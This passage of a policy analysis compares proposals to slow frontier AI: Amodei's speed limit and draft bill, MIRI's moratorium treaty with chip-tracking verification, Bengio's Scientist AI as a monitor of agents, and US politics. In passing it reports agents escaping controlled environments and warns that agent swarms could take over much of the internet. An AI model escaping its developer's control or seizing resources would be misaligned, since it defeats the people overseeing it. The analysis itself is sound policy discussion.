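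The speed limit is the possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, compared with 14 days under Anthropic's own rule. The company could keep using its previous model meanwhile, so the successor would arrive later by less than the full wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, then during a wait of w days the company completes work that would have taken w/s days with the new model. The delay is therefore

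w × (1 − 1/s).

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI assistance explains all of this acceleration, and four new models a year contribute equally, then each model speeds up research by a factor s of about 1.19, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays each successor by only 10 to 14 days. If a single new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would cause a delay of 30 to 45 days. The rule would slow development only slightly at first and have more effect as AI became better at AI research. Testers would gain the full 60 to 90 days even when the delay was small.

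Anthropic had already given members of Congress a draft bill that is weaker in some respects. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

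The draft would make it difficult to halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court hearing would protect companies from poorly explained orders like the one against Fable 5, but a judge might demand evidence that nobody could gather before the harm occurred.

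Sanders thinks slowing down is too weak a response. When he introduced his bill, he compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who needs to brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Amodei's September essay warned that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, delaying each model by two weeks would help little unless testing found the fault. Casar objects to relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. A law like the one Amodei outlines would partly meet that objection, because outsiders would check the companies' work.

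Other critics worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation protects the companies that help to write it. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking this. The draft builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so small companies would avoid the cost of compliance. But the bill would override some state laws, which could spare Anthropic from stricter rules. A speed limit might also help today's leaders, since companies that are behind have more need to move quickly.

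Amodei's plan leaves developers free to choose their designs and gives them no particular reason to abandon general-purpose agents for a different kind of AI. It would reward better testing and monitoring, because a company that could show sooner that its model was safe could move on sooner. There is little evidence yet that embedded evaluators make models safer, because Anthropic has only just begun working with them.

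Companies might find it difficult to slow down together without a new law, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### A long moratorium by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has proposed a much stricter international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction.

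The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the congressional bill, so it would have prohibited training R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Countries could allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing AI applications, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

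Repairing a finished model would be easier under the treaty than under the reported terms of the American pause, because the treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word on a billion words of new examples takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of that limit. Congress could adopt a similar allowance, but inspectors would need to know what each repair was for, because a small amount of further training can also remove safeguards or add dangerous skills.

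Countries would verify the limits mainly by tracking chips. They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could check how the owners used it. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a hidden group of that size would need five years to reach the limit on training. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, which could reduce the growing danger of cheating that Gan found in a mutual pause. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help find secret sites.

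Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits. If researchers cut the operations needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²³ in about two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research on more efficient training and other work that could lead to superintelligence. Such a ban is hard to verify because researchers can develop an idea with little equipment. It could also stop work that would have led to a safer design. Gans's comparison of bans on research and bans on use suggests that this loss could be large for ordinary harms. MIRI's researchers are concerned with extinction, and they consider the loss worth accepting to reduce that danger.

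The moratorium has no end date. It would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers that prompted the moratorium, but nobody has yet designed a test for that. The coalition could keep the restrictions for decades because the problem remained unsolved or because governments could not agree that it had been solved. The proposal also allows countries to take forceful action against a state that builds dangerous AI outside the agreement. This might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

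Scher and colleagues thought their limits would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them at once, but warned that new methods could make the limits less effective. They also acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt them.

### Narrow tools and Bengio's alternative

Narrow AI tools, including many for medical research, could continue under both the congressional bill and the MIRI treaty. ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is a tenth of the bill's threshold and about equal to the treaty's limit. Casar said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

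However, these tools would not replace most of what companies sell. A protein model cannot write software or answer a customer's letter, so a company barred from training a better general model might keep selling its old one. Money and researchers would move to narrow tools only if customers wanted more of them or if the halt lasted long enough to make frontier work unattractive. No government has yet halted frontier training, so there is no direct evidence that this shift would happen.

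In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of general AI, called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to develop medicines or study AI safety, and developers could use it to guard other systems. For example, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software could block the action if the chance was too high.

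A system like this would reduce the danger from an AI pursuing its own goals, but people could still misuse its answers. Somebody could also make it behave much like an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the best next step towards a goal and then carries out that step. Companies want agents because they save labour, so many would not accept an adviser that leaves all the work to them.

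In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop the design, with about $30 million. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares. A restriction on autonomous agents could attract more investors to Bengio's approach, but a pause based only on computing power might deter them. A Scientist AI as knowledgeable as the leading models could well need more than 10²⁵ operations, so the congressional bill would stop its training too. Exempting non-agentic systems would solve that problem only if officials could reliably recognise them and prevent developers from later turning them into agents.

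### The Trump administration and the next Congress

President Trump opposes all of the compulsory halts. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may not have meant the technology that Sanders wants to ban, because he also announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But he said plainly that he would not stifle the industry's growth, and described AI development as a race with China that the United States was winning.

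His Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation it describes as overly burdensome and rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. Companies can instead voluntarily share models with the government before release, under a process that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* dates to a June 2026 order. The administration also used export controls that month to restrict Fable 5, so it has been willing to stop the use of a particular model when it saw a threat.

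The administration has also begun to cooperate with China by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help governments respond to an accident, but it falls far short of the inspections that MIRI's treaty would require. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

The two bills were still in committee in November and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. One of the bill's original supporters, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

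Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats would need considerable Republican support to enact a compulsory pause while Trump is in office. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

Some Republicans share the sponsors' concerns. The former White House adviser Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September, and ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after agents escaped from controlled environments. But it is easier to agree that AI needs oversight than to agree to stop training it. Landes also notes that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in the midterms, mainly because voters objected to noise, higher electricity bills and strain on local services. Those voters do not necessarily want a national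 pause.

A law on testing, incident reports or outside auditors has a better chance of passing than a compulsory pause. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has circulated a draft on frontier AI that includes independent verification organisations, and Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators. Congress could combine parts of the two without stopping any training. Unless a serious accident changes Trump's mind or many Republican votes, a compulsory American pause is unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029.
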